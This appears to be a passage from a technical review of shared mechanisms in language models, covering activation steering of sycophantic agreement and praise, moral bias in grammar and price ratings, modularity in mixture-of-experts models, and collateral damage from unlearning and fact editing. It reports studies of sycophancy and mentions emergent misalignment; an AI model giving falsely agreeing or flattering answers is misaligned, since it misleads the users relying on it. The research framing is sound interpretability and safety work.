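| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
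| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The team also steered each behaviour with the directions for the other two removed. Steering still worked for praise and for both kinds of agreement. If praise steering had worked only because its direction included some agreement, it should have stopped working.

In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, however, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The model seems to represent first that an answer agrees with the user, and only later whether the agreement is false. Whether the two behaviours share a mechanism therefore depends on which layers one examines. An intervention in the early layers might affect both behaviours, while one in later layers can change either alone.

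The separation is less clear on harder questions because steering had less effect. On questions about common misconceptions, even strong steering raised sycophantic agreement by only 2.9 points, from 49.8%, while genuine agreement rose by 0.1 points. Steering along the praise direction had no effect on agreement there, but those questions were not a natural test of praise itself.

These results also explain how earlier researchers could steer sycophancy as if it were one trait. A direction computed from examples that mix praise with agreement will overlap with the directions for both, so adding it changes both. Steering then makes praise and agreement look as if they share a mechanism, because the researchers' examples combined them.

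Small side effects are harder to interpret. In *PERSONA* (2026), the directions for being nervous and being careless had a correlation of 0.60. Steering a model only toward nervousness also made it more careless, but only 18% as much. This could come from a partly shared mechanism, or from a nervousness direction that accidentally includes some carelessness. Removing the overlap would help distinguish these explanations.

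Removing the overlap can make steering less effective. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) forced the directions for five personality traits to be at right angles, which made the traits less dependent on one another but also made steering much less effective. If the second trait stops changing once the overlap is removed, researchers therefore need to check that the first still responds. The result is easier to interpret if the second trait keeps changing, as Hahm's team found with their invented characters.

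### Moral value in ratings of grammar and price

Ablation tests whether the model normally uses a component, which steering alone can't establish. It can mislead in the two ways already seen with Nadaf's experiments. The random component used for comparison may carry less of the model's activity than the chosen one, and the ablation may destroy the model's ability to do the task along with the traits.

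Cho and colleagues used a related design to study three kinds of value that people easily distinguish: moral, grammatical and economic. They wrote sentences about 17 actions, from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, each in four versions with different numbers of grammatical errors. In a second set, they paired each action with one of four objects with different prices, such as a cheap or an expensive watch. Morality was therefore almost uncorrelated with grammar or price in the sentences themselves.

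The models' ratings were often correlated anyway. People rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at 8.22 on a scale from −10 to 10, while Qwen2.5 7B rated it −3.77. Its grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with people's moral ratings of the same sentences. Gemma 3 4B's price ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with its own moral ratings and only 0.03 with actual prices.

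Immoral content lowered the ratings for grammar and price, but bad grammar and low prices barely affected the moral ratings. If the models had a single feature for "good" behind all their ratings, bad grammar should have lowered the moral ratings too. The results look more like moral information interfering with the other judgements.

To test this, the researchers intervened on the direction for morality. Ordinary ablation had no reliable effect, so they subtracted twice the usual amount:

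h′ = h − 2(d·h)d

An intervention that reversed the moral signal instead of removing it made Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings more accurate and raised the correlation between its price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Two other models showed similar improvements.

The improvement from reversing the signal makes more sense if the model also carries moral information elsewhere, which the reversed signal cancels. If the direction carried all the moral interference, reversing it would instead make immoral sentences look too grammatical, which is just as inaccurate. Cho and colleagues also suspect that redundancy might explain why ordinary ablation failed.

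The models' ratings of animal sizes, the temperatures of US states and the wetness of different kinds of weather served as a control. The intervention did not affect these ratings, so it had not caused general damage. A different control, reversing a matched random direction, would test whether reversing any direction of that size would have improved the grammar ratings.

The team also tested whether the rarity or unpleasantness of immoral sentences could explain the correlations. Immoral sentences might seem ungrammatical because immoral and ungrammatical sentences are both rare in training text, but adjusting for how predictable each sentence was left the correlation in Qwen2.5 7B intact. Across morally neutral sentences about pleasant and unpleasant events, pleasantness was significantly correlated with grammar ratings in only 1 of 11 models, but with price ratings in 8 of 19. So part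 of the apparent moral effect on prices may be a reaction to unpleasant content.

The confusion probably begins in pre-training, because models without post-training also had correlated internal representations. Cho and colleagues suggest that the word "good" contributes, since people use it to describe deeds, sentences and objects. That would be another learned coupling, but nobody has tested this by pre-training a model on text without the ambiguity.

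Many models could avoid the confusion in their answers. The researchers told the models with a significant correlation to reason step by step before giving a rating. After that, none of the 11 models that had linked moral and grammar ratings still showed a significant correlation, and 4 of the 19 that had linked moral and price ratings still did. Larger models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no confusion even without this instruction.

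In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between moral and grammar ratings was 0.48 with the standard prompt, 0.72 when the prompt included sample ratings, and 0.16 with step-by-step reasoning. A behavioural test can therefore miss a shared mechanism or exaggerate its importance, depending on the prompt. The test measured only the ratings, so the overlap between morality and grammar may remain inside the models even when reasoning reduces it in their answers.

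## How far does modularity in trained networks limit shared mechanisms?

A network is modular if separate parts of it serve separate traits, so that a developer could change one part and expect the other traits to stay the same. An intervention on Qwen2.5 7B's moral direction changed its ratings of grammar and price but not its ratings of animal sizes, so shared mechanisms don't connect everything in a network.

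Ordinary training seems to produce modules that are only partly separate, although researchers can train models to have more distinct ones. The evidence so far concerns subjects and languages, such as mathematics and Arabic, rather than traits such as flattery.

### Pleiotropy within modules

A complex organism would be hard to improve if every gene affected every trait, because a better eye might come with a worse wing. *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Wagner and Altenberg, 1996) argues that modularity reduces this problem. In a modular organism, a gene can still affect many traits, but most of them serve the same function. For example, three genes might influence the same four traits of the eye while three others influence the traits of the wing, with each group having only weak effects on the other organ.

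When researchers switched on the fruit fly gene *eyeless* in the wrong places, flies grew extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae, complete with corneas and light-sensitive cells. The gene changed many features at once, all of them parts of an eye.

Modularity therefore limits pleiotropy but doesn't eliminate it. If a chatbot's warmth and flattery depended on one module and its arithmetic on another, a developer could reduce the flattery without harming the arithmetic, but might still lose the warmth.

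Biological modules are not fully separate either. Bertolero, Blevins and colleagues (2019), in *The human brain's network architecture is genetically encoded by modular pleiotropy*, found that the connections of each brain network have a mostly separate set of genes, except at hubs that link several networks. Welch and Waxman (2003), in *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, modelled the handicap that complex organisms face in adapting, and found that modularity, which confines mutations to a subset of traits, reduced it only to a limited extent.

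It is unclear how modules evolve. Wagner and Altenberg suggest that they may form when selection changes one function while holding the others steady, because this favours genetic changes that weaken the links between functions. Holding every function steady is unlikely to have the same effect. Pre-training rewards better prediction on all kinds of text at once, which has no obvious counterpart to selection that changes only one function, so there is no strong reason to expect a language model to become modular by itself.

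### How a mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts

The design of many recent language models looks modular. In an ordinary model, every token passes through the same large block of weights in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this block with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. This gives the model more weights without a matching increase in computation.

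A small component called the router makes the choice. It multiplies the token's activation x by a matrix W to get one score per expert, then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p = softmax(Wx)

The router selects the k experts with the highest values of p. If K is the set of selected experts and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the layer's output is

y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the experts i in K

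Suppose a layer has four experts with p = (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) and k = 2. The output is 0.50E₁(x) + 0.30E₂(x), and the other two experts are not used for this token. Some models rescale the chosen weights to add up to 1, which would make them 0.625 and 0.375. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token and add their outputs to the sum.

A router could settle on a few favourites and leave the other experts idle. To prevent this, developers often add a load-balancing loss to the training objective:

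L = n Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is that expert's average value of p. The loss is high when the same experts receive most of the tokens, so it pushes the router to use all the experts about equally.

### Why sparse routing does not create modules

These formulas contain no terms for subjects or traits. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that the router only multiplies activations by a matrix, so tokens with similar activations must go to similar experts. They confirmed this in five models. Tokens with very different activations can also go to the same experts. The router therefore assigns tokens to experts according to how the model already represents text, and if the model's representations of two traits are entangled, routing won't separate them.

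Routing can also change between a prompt and its answer. In the deeper layers of some models, prompts on unrelated subjects used nearly the same experts, but their routing diverged once the models began to answer. Traits such as flattery appear in the answers, so a map of expert use based only on prompts could miss the experts involved in those traits.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found even more overlap. They grouped exam questions into nine fields, such as mathematics and law, and identified the most heavily used experts for each. For each pair of fields, they divided the number of these experts that both fields shared by the total number found in either field. This ratio averaged about 0.87 in each of three models. In a model that uses eight experts per token, two fields therefore typically shared seven or eight of their top eight. One of the three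 models already had shared experts, which its developers had added so that the others could specialise.

The exam format probably causes some of this overlap. By default, the researchers recorded routing at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions tend to end similarly whatever their subject.

Heavy use of an expert doesn't show that the model depends on it. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed individual experts from three models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting the next token. They tested four statistics that developers use to decide which experts to delete, such as how often the router chooses each one. None reliably predicted which removals would do more damage.

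Redundancy can hide an expert's contribution, because other experts can compensate when it is removed. Backup routes can hide a feature's contribution in the same way. In the early and middle layers of a model called OLMoE, removing seven of the eight experts active for a token made the correct next token only about 8% less probable on average, compared with 35% in the last layer.

A network with separate experts still uses the same attention layers for every subject, and all its experts read from and add to the same stream of activations. A persona feature in that stream could therefore influence many experts at once, even if each one were narrowly specialized.

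### Six families of experts in Command A+

To find out whether experts form modules, researchers have to remove a group of them and see what else breaks. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria did this in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026), using Command A+, an open-weights model from Cohere. It has 218 billion weights, of which about 25 billion are active for any token. Each layer has 128 experts, from which the router chooses eight for each token, and one more that is always on.

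The team first recorded which experts the model favoured for six kinds of material: mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. For each kind, they grouped the 16 most strongly favoured experts into a family. They fixed the families and their expected roles before removing any experts, so they couldn't adjust them to suit the results.

They then blocked one family at a time in every layer, which forced the router to choose other experts. To count as a module, a family had to meet two conditions:

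- Removing it had to harm its own material more than removing 16 random experts did. The threshold was the average damage from about ten random draws plus two standard deviations.
- The worst damage to any other material of the same type (another language, or another ability) could be at most a third of the damage to its own.

A basic version of the test used only the measured values. To account for statistical uncertainty, a strict version also required the family to pass when the low end of the range for damage to its own material was compared with the high end for damage elsewhere.

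In the main results, damage is the rise in the model's average prediction error per token, measured in nats. A rise of 0.69 nats means the model gives the correct next token half the probability it gave before.

| Family removed | Damage to its own material | Threshold from random experts | Worst damage elsewhere | Ratio | Basic test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 24% | Pass | Pass |
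| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 33% | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 59% | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) | 22% | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 35% | Fail | Fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | Not given | – | Fail | Fail |

Only the Arabic family passed the strict test. Removing it made the correct next token in Arabic text about six times less probable. The result was almost the same in the full-precision model, so compressing the model for the main tests had not blurred the boundaries.

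Several families were close to the threshold. Spanish passed the basic test by 0.002 nats, and code failed it by 0.009. Spanish had looked more clearly separate on another collection of texts. But on the Wikipedia articles used for the table, removing the Spanish experts made the model worse at Arabic, although the two families shared only two experts.

### Why the verdict on mathematics changed

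Mathematics failed the strict test even though its ratio was slightly lower than Arabic's. The damage was small compared with the uncertainty, so this failure alone shows only that the evidence for a module was too weak, not that mathematics is entangled with something else.

The figures in the table measure how well the model predicted the text of a correct solution it was shown. Testing whether the model could solve the problems itself gave better evidence of entanglement. On that test, removing the mathematics family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points in mathematics and 11 points in general reasoning. The loss in general reasoning was therefore about two-thirds of the loss in mathematics, which is twice the limit.

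Salomone and colleagues suggest that mathematics and general reasoning share some machinery, and that the damage to it shows only when a task requires reasoning. This is plausible, since a model can often predict the next word of a written solution without being able to find the solution. But the mathematics test had only 25 questions, compared with 80 on the general test, so a 16-point drop in mathematics is a difference of just four answers.

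Code gave the opposite pattern. Removing the family of code experts made the model much worse at predicting the text of programming problems, but it still solved as many of the 60 test problems as before. The experts clearly help to process code, but the test was too small to show whether the model needs them to write code.

The one-third rule may also be too strict for families with small effects, because it doesn't subtract the general damage caused by removing any 16 experts. For a family such as Chinese, removing 16 random experts might have caused part of the 0.37 nats of damage to English.

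To check their method, the researchers also examined Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which earlier work had found separate experts for languages and tasks. Their routing analysis found the same separation. But for this model they report overlaps in routing, not damage from removal, so the results don't confirm that the removal test would detect a module.

The study did not test any experts connected with safety, so it doesn't show whether refusal or honesty has its own experts in Command A+, or whether removing those experts would leave the model's other traits unchanged.

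### Specialists smaller than a subject

The families may blur because experts specialise in something narrower than a subject. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) had a language model describe hundreds of experts in three models, based on the texts to which each expert contributed most. They then tested whether each description could be used to distinguish new texts that strongly engaged the expert from texts that did not, and most descriptions did well.

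The experts performed tasks such as completing chemical names or closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for technical documents. An expert that closes brackets is useful in both mathematics and physics papers, so removing it would harm the model's performance on both. A few experts were closer to subject specialists, including one active mainly in patents and legal documents.

The team also wrote new prompts to match the descriptions of 30 experts. In most cases, the matching expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. On prompts written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. An expert chosen at random would be left out more often, 87.5% of the time, because the model uses only 8 of 64 experts per token. The test also estimated each expert's contribution without removing the expert, so some experts may have been unnecessary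 because other parts of the model could do the same work.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied the individual neurons inside each expert. They scored a neuron's importance for a kind of text by combining how active it was, how much weight the router gave its expert, and how strongly its output could change the activations. They then compared the most important 6.25% of neurons for different samples of text.

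Across six models, two samples from the same domain, such as medicine or code, shared 58–74% of their most important neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains. Random sets of this size would share about 6%, so the domains are only partly separate.

These neurons were spread unevenly across experts. For a typical domain, 13–23% of experts held more than their share of the neurons important to that domain alone, and together these experts held 66–83% of those neurons. The same experts also held neurons for other domains. Experts with more of a domain's neurons tended to receive more of its text, with median rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.67 depending on the model.

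This helps reconcile the earlier findings. The router can favour certain experts for medical text because they contain many neurons useful for medicine. Removing one of those experts can still harm performance on other subjects, because it also removes neurons useful for them.

Zhou's team also found that multiple-choice questions and free-text tasks on similar material shared only 35% of their important neurons on average, while two samples in the same format shared more than 60%. Overlap between mathematics exams and chemistry exams could therefore come from the exam format.

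Different abilities depend on partly different neurons, even within the same experts. Researchers showed this by removing half the neurons from the experts of a Qwen3 model. When they kept the neurons that were most important across eleven domains, the model solved 4% of the problems in one programming test. When they measured importance on only five domains in which the model writes out its answers, it solved 66.8% and still kept 80% of its original performance on multiple-choice tasks.

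### Training a model to be modular

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) shows that a small change to training can produce much clearer modules. In a standard mixture-of-experts model, the router can send each token to any of the experts. In the paper's model, also called EMO, the router must send all the tokens of a document to experts in the same limited pool. A document usually has one main subject, so this encourages groups of experts to specialise in subjects, even though the documents aren't labelled.

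The router forms the pool by averaging p over all the document's tokens and keeping the d experts with the highest averages. It then picks each token's eight experts from that pool. If d is 32, every token in an article about heart disease would use eight of the same 32 experts, while an article about elections could have a different pool. The researchers varied d at random during training so that the model would work with pools of many sizes.

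Training EMO also required a change to how the load-balancing loss is calculated. Developers often calculate this loss over a few documents at a time, which pushes the tokens of each document to spread across many experts. EMO calculates it over many more documents, so the model can use all its experts evenly overall while each document uses only some of them.

The team trained EMO and a standard model with the same architecture on a trillion tokens. Both have 14 billion weights, of which 1 billion are active for each token. For each subject in two broad exam collections, the team deleted all but the most relevant experts.

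| Experts kept | Points lost by EMO | Points lost by the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 1 | About 10 |
| 12.5% | About 3 | About 15 |

The full EMO model scored slightly lower than the standard model on four of five groups of tests, by 0.8 to 1.9 points, and 0.4 points higher on the fifth. When the researchers grouped tokens by which experts processed them, EMO's groups corresponded to topics such as health or US politics, while the standard model's corresponded to types of word, such as prepositions and proper names.

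EMO's test differs from the one on Command A+, so the results are not directly comparable. Keeping only one group of experts shows whether that group is enough for a subject. Removing the group shows whether the model needs it and whether the model can handle other subjects without it. EMO could pass the first test and still fail the second if, for example, it also relied heavily on its physics experts for mathematics.

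In a further experiment, closer to what a developer would want, the researchers took 32 experts out of EMO, trained them further as a separate model, and put them back. The full model improved, but less than the separate one did. They do not report whether the change affected other subjects, which is the main question for anyone trying to avoid side effects.

### Modules for subjects and modules for traits

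Mixture-of-experts models are partly modular by default. Their neurons separate by subject much better than chance, but their experts mix subjects, and in Command A+ only one of six families, Arabic, was clearly separate. Arabic may be easier to separate because it has its own script and vocabulary, whereas mathematics and general reasoning need many of the same operations. Salomone and colleagues could not test this explanation with only one success.

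Training can produce sharper modules with little downside, and this seems to work best when done from the start. When Wang, Bhagia and Min applied the pool rule to a standard model after pre-training, the model showed only signs of modularity. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that the ranking of neurons by importance changed considerably during pre-training, somewhat in the first round of fine-tuning, and hardly at all after that.

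EMO's method is better suited to separating subjects than traits. People write both warmly and coldly about medicine, and both honestly and dishonestly about money, so grouping text by document would probably spread each trait across many modules. To give a trait its own module, developers would need to group the training text by trait or use a method such as gradient masking, which controls the weights that each kind of data can change.

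Subject-specific modules could still help contain a trait that a model learns in one subject. Researchers could fine-tune only EMO's medical experts on bad medical advice, keep every other weight fixed, and then ask the model about cars and money. If it gave bad advice only about medicine, the modular structure would have stopped emergent misalignment from spreading. They could then repeat the training with the attention layers free to change. If misalignment now spread to the other subjects, it would have done so through parts of the network that all subjects share.

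## What does collateral damage from unlearning and editing reveal?

When researchers removed the mathematics experts from Command A+, the model also got worse at general reasoning. Similar side effects occur in unlearning, which means training a model to lose chosen knowledge without retraining it from scratch, and in model editing, which changes individual facts a model has learned. For example, *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) notes that unlearning virology can make a model worse at questions about allergies.

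If removing A from a model harms B, the two may share structure inside it. But an imprecise method would harm B even if they shared none, just as overwriting weights at random would. Researchers can separate these explanations by applying one method to several models that differ in how much structure A and B share. In the first experiment of this kind, more sharing led to more damage. Other experiments show that the choice of method also has a large effect, so the amount of damage alone is a poor measure of sharing.

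### What to forget and what to keep

Researchers use a forget set, which covers the knowledge they want to remove, and a retain set, which covers the knowledge they want to keep. They measure the model's loss on each. One common method, weighted gradient ascent, minimises

L(θ) = L_retain(θ) − λL_forget(θ)

Here θ again stands for the model's weights, and λ sets how hard the method pushes for forgetting. The method repeats three steps:

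1. Take one batch of text from each set.
2. Calculate the loss on both. In the forget batch, multiply each token's loss by p^α, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If α is 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.9 counts about twice as much as one with a probability of 0.001, so the method concentrates on what the model knows best.
3. Change the weights slightly to lower L, which pushes the retain loss down and the forget loss up.

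The gradient calculation used earlier for training also applies here. For a small step of size η, the change in the loss on some other subject B is roughly

ΔL_B ≈ ηλ∇L_B·∇L_forget − η∇L_B·∇L_retain

The first product is the damage from forgetting, which is large when B and the forget set depend on the same combinations of weights. The second is the repair from continued training on the retain set. Two subjects can therefore overlap equally with the forget set but be damaged by different amounts, because training on the retain set repairs one more than the other.

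Stronger unlearning usually removes more of the forget set and damages more of the rest. Researchers therefore try several settings and plot the damage to the retain set against the amount of forgetting. The settings that no other setting beats on both measures form a trade-off curve. A fair comparison of two models uses the damage at the same level of forgetting on each curve.

*PreUnlearn* (2026) measures the damage to B as the rise in loss on B divided by the rise in loss on the forget set. The ratio is 0 if the method leaves the loss on B unchanged and 1 if it raises both losses equally.

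### Confining biology to a few weights

To vary how much structure two subjects share, researchers need some control over where a model stores what it learns. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that masks gradients so that each kind of training text changes only a chosen part of the network.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model on Wikipedia with a small group of weights reserved for biology, then set those weights to zero. This gave a better trade-off between removing biology knowledge and keeping other knowledge than leaving biology articles out of the training data, but the model learned general knowledge 6% more slowly.

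Masking can work better than filtering because labels are never perfect. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it normally. With masking, unlabelled biology text still tends to update the biology weights, because those weights already handle the subject. Shilov and colleagues call this absorption.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, which stores dangerous knowledge in modules that developers can switch on or off for different users. Anthropic warns that some capabilities might be too entangled with general knowledge for any such method to separate them cleanly.

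### Six models with different amounts of entanglement

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used masking for a different purpose. They kept the biology weights in place and tested whether unlearning was easier in less entangled models, meaning models in which two bodies of knowledge share less internal structure.

They trained six models with 254 million weights each on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an adjacent set, and everything else was the retain set. In each of the 16 layers, the team reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. A masked training step treated the articles in three ways:

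| Articles | Change to normal training | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| All biology articles | Cancel the updates to all other weights | Biology weights only |
| A random 10% of the other articles | Switch off the biology weights while the model reads | All except the biology weights |
| The remaining 90% of the other articles | None | All weights |

The six models trained on the same text, with masking applied only during the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps.

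To check that masking had reduced entanglement, the team took 1,024 passages from each set and averaged the final-layer activations over each passage. Each passage then became a point, and each subject a cloud of points. Three measures compared the clouds:

- The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between them. A lower score means less entanglement.
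- The maximum mean discrepancy is the distance between the clouds' averages after a transformation that also makes differences in shape count.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto 512 random lines and measures how far the points of one would have to move to match the other.

All three showed biology separating further from the other subjects as masking increased. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, which left three models more entangled and three less. Masking treated the retain and adjacent sets alike, yet they also separated, by a third to a quarter as much. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption caused this, since medical articles contain a good deal of unlabelled biology.

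### How much damage entanglement caused

The team then made every model unlearn biology with three methods: weighted gradient ascent, weight divergence regularisation and representation misdirection. Weight divergence regularisation trains the model on the retain set while pushing its weights as far as possible from their starting values. Representation misdirection pushes the activations for biology text toward random directions while holding those for other text in place.

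The comparison below was made when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. Each figure is the damage in the most entangled model divided by the damage in the least entangled ones.

| Unlearning method | Damage to the retain set | Damage to the adjacent set |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times | Higher, but the error ranges overlap |
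| Representation misdirection | About 4 times | No clear difference |

Entanglement therefore seems to be one cause of collateral damage. Neither the data nor the unlearning method can explain the differences, because both were the same for all six models.

The evidence is strongest for weighted gradient ascent. With weight divergence regularisation, the error ranges for the retain set also overlapped. This method uses no biology text, which may be why the overlap between biology and other subjects mattered less. Representation misdirection did roughly a hundred times less damage to the retain set than weight divergence regularisation, so its fourfold difference is between two very small amounts. The model with 20% masking also did about as well under representation misdirection as the least entangled group.

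Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed more than entanglement. In the masked steps, the models trained on ordinary text with their biology weights switched off, which may have made them more robust to later changes to those weights. That robustness is arguably a kind of disentanglement, but the three measures would not detect it directly because they compare only final-layer activations. The team also trained only one model at each level of masking. They repeated each unlearning run five times, which shows how much unlearning varies, but not how much the results would vary if they trained the six models again.

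### Same model, different damage

Rinberg and colleagues varied the unlearning method instead. They took 584 topics from a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, found related Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from each topic, and generated 352,961 questions. They tested Llama 3 8B after each of eight kinds of unlearning. All eight methods reduced accuracy most near the target and less further away, but they differed in how much damage they did and how far it spread. Accuracy recovered smoothly with distance under one method, but remained much lower than the original model's on every topic under two others.

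The pattern for each method was nearly the same in three other base models, so Rinberg and colleagues conclude that ripple effects are a property of the method. That conclusion seems too strong given Wybitul's experiment. The four base models had all undergone ordinary training, so their knowledge of biology may have been about equally entangled. If so, comparing them could not have revealed an effect of entanglement.

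Rinberg's team also distinguishes two causes of such damage. Some damage is unavoidable because a model could rebuild the removed knowledge from harmless information unless that is removed too. Other damage comes from co-occurrence, which resembles a learned coupling. For instance, unlearning facts about one scientist might suppress knowledge of another who often appears in the same texts, even if their work is unrelated.

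Some losses are legitimate, since a model that had never seen the deleted data might also do worse on related material. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) therefore compared unlearned image classifiers with a classifier retrained from scratch without the deleted images, and counted only the difference as collateral damage.

In a simple linear model, deleting one example by gradient ascent provably adds an error to each remaining example that grows with the square of its overlap with the deleted one. Doubling the overlap therefore makes the added error about four times as large.

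The main experiment deleted half the couch pictures from a collection with 100 kinds of object. The table gives the share of training images that each classifier recognised.

| Classifier | All remaining images | Remaining couches | Deleted couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 99.9% | 99.7% | 47.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 68.6% |
| Dolgova and Stich's method | 99.4% | 97.4% | 53.4% |

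Gradient ascent lowered performance on the remaining couch images by 33 points, a drop obscured by the average over all remaining images. Dolgova and Stich instead trained a small second network on the remaining images most similar to the deleted ones, then trained the main classifier to match its predictions for the deleted couches. The classifier forgot more of the deleted images this way, with less damage to the rest, although both methods started from the same network. Deleted and remaining couches clearly share features in that network, but most of the damage to the remaining ones was avoidable. The experiments covered only image classifiers, and the deleted images were all similar.

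### Which facts survive unlearning

The method can even reverse the effect of entanglement. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied facts about Harry Potter and about US senators in four language models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. For each subject, they built a network linking names that appeared together in the source texts. A question scored higher if it mentioned more names or names closer to the central figures. A central figure added 1 to the score, and someone two links away added 0.85², or about 0.72.

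They compared two unlearning methods. WHP, named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter*, trains the model to give generic continuations in place of the facts it is meant to forget. The other method uses gradient ascent on those facts, with a penalty for changing other answers.

| | Before unlearning | After WHP | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a question's score and correct recall | 0.39 to 0.51 | 0.16 to 0.33 | −0.14 to −0.25 |
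| Recall when rewording raises a low score | Not given | From 11% to 69% | From 13% to 4% |
| Recall when rewording lowers a high score | Not given | From 74% to 12% | From 37% to 62% |

Well-connected facts were the most likely to survive WHP and the least likely to survive gradient ascent. This reversal occurred in all eight combinations of model and subject. Shah and colleagues suggest that WHP hides the facts without removing the routes to them. Well-connected facts share weights with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly.

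The rewording experiment is weaker evidence about the models' internal structure than it looks. Rewording a text to raise its score, for example by replacing a pronoun with a name, also gives the model an extra clue. Such clues could explain the higher recall after WHP, though not the lower recall after gradient ascent. The score also describes connections in the texts, and nobody measured whether the corresponding facts shared weights in the models.

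### One fact in several places

A model may keep even a single fact in more than one store. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested whether a model that learns a fact in one format can use it in others. The study followed 230 facts, such as the capital of France, through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all the formats drew on one store, a model that could recall a fact in one format should have been able to recall it in any other format it had already mastered. The model failed to do so in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test this.

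The team then searched other models for small sets of neurons and attention heads that supported one fact in one format. In OLMo-2 7B, removing such a set for a country's official language cut accuracy in the target format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%.

The search favored sets of components whose removal did not affect the other question formats, so it would have missed any components that all the formats share. The result shows that a model has some separate machinery for each format, but the model may also have common machinery. Multiple-choice and true-or-false questions were harder to isolate than open questions. The tests covered only simple facts that the models knew well.

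The separation was less complete when the model reasoned step by step. In one test on Gemma 2 9B, removing the components for another format lowered accuracy by at most 8% when the model answered directly, but by 11% to 31% when it reasoned first. The model apparently draws on several stores when it reasons. Researchers who ask only for direct answers could miss collateral damage, or conclude that a fact is gone when the model could still recover it.

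### Editing a single fact

Model editing offers a more precise test because the intended change is so small. A well-known method called ROME treats one weight matrix W in a middle layer as a lookup table. The activations for "the capital of France" act as a key k, and the product Wk is a value that leads the model to say "Paris". To change the answer, an editor finds a value v that would produce the new one and adjusts the matrix so that the old key retrieves it. In its simplest form, the edit is

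W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ/(k·k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. (ROME's full formula also allows for which keys are common in ordinary text.) For a different fact with key m, the retrieved value changes by

W′m − Wm = (v − Wk)(k·m)/(k·k)

A fact whose key is at right angles to k is unaffected. A fact whose key has the same length as k and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with it receives 30% of the change, whatever the fact is about. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) notes that ROME has no explicit mechanism for protecting other facts in the same matrix. MEMIT, a successor that can insert thousands of facts at once, has none either, and unrelated behaviour drifts as edits accumulate.

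Some ripple effects are desirable. If an edit gives a politician a new spouse, the model should also change its answer about the politician's mother-in-law. The RippleEdits benchmark tests about 5,000 edits for such consequences. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), weight-editing methods scored below 50% on it. So facts that follow logically from one another often fail to change together, which fits the evidence for separate stores.

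Editing one fact can also change a model's output for unrelated facts. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, tried to predict these side effects from the unedited model. They measured the cosine similarity between two facts' activations in one middle layer, then edited one fact and recorded how much the model's output for the other changed. Across five editing methods and three models, the rank correlation between similarity and change was between 0.70 and 0.92. They chose their 1,000 pairs of facts to cover a wide range of side effects, which probably makes the correlations higher than they would be for random pairs.

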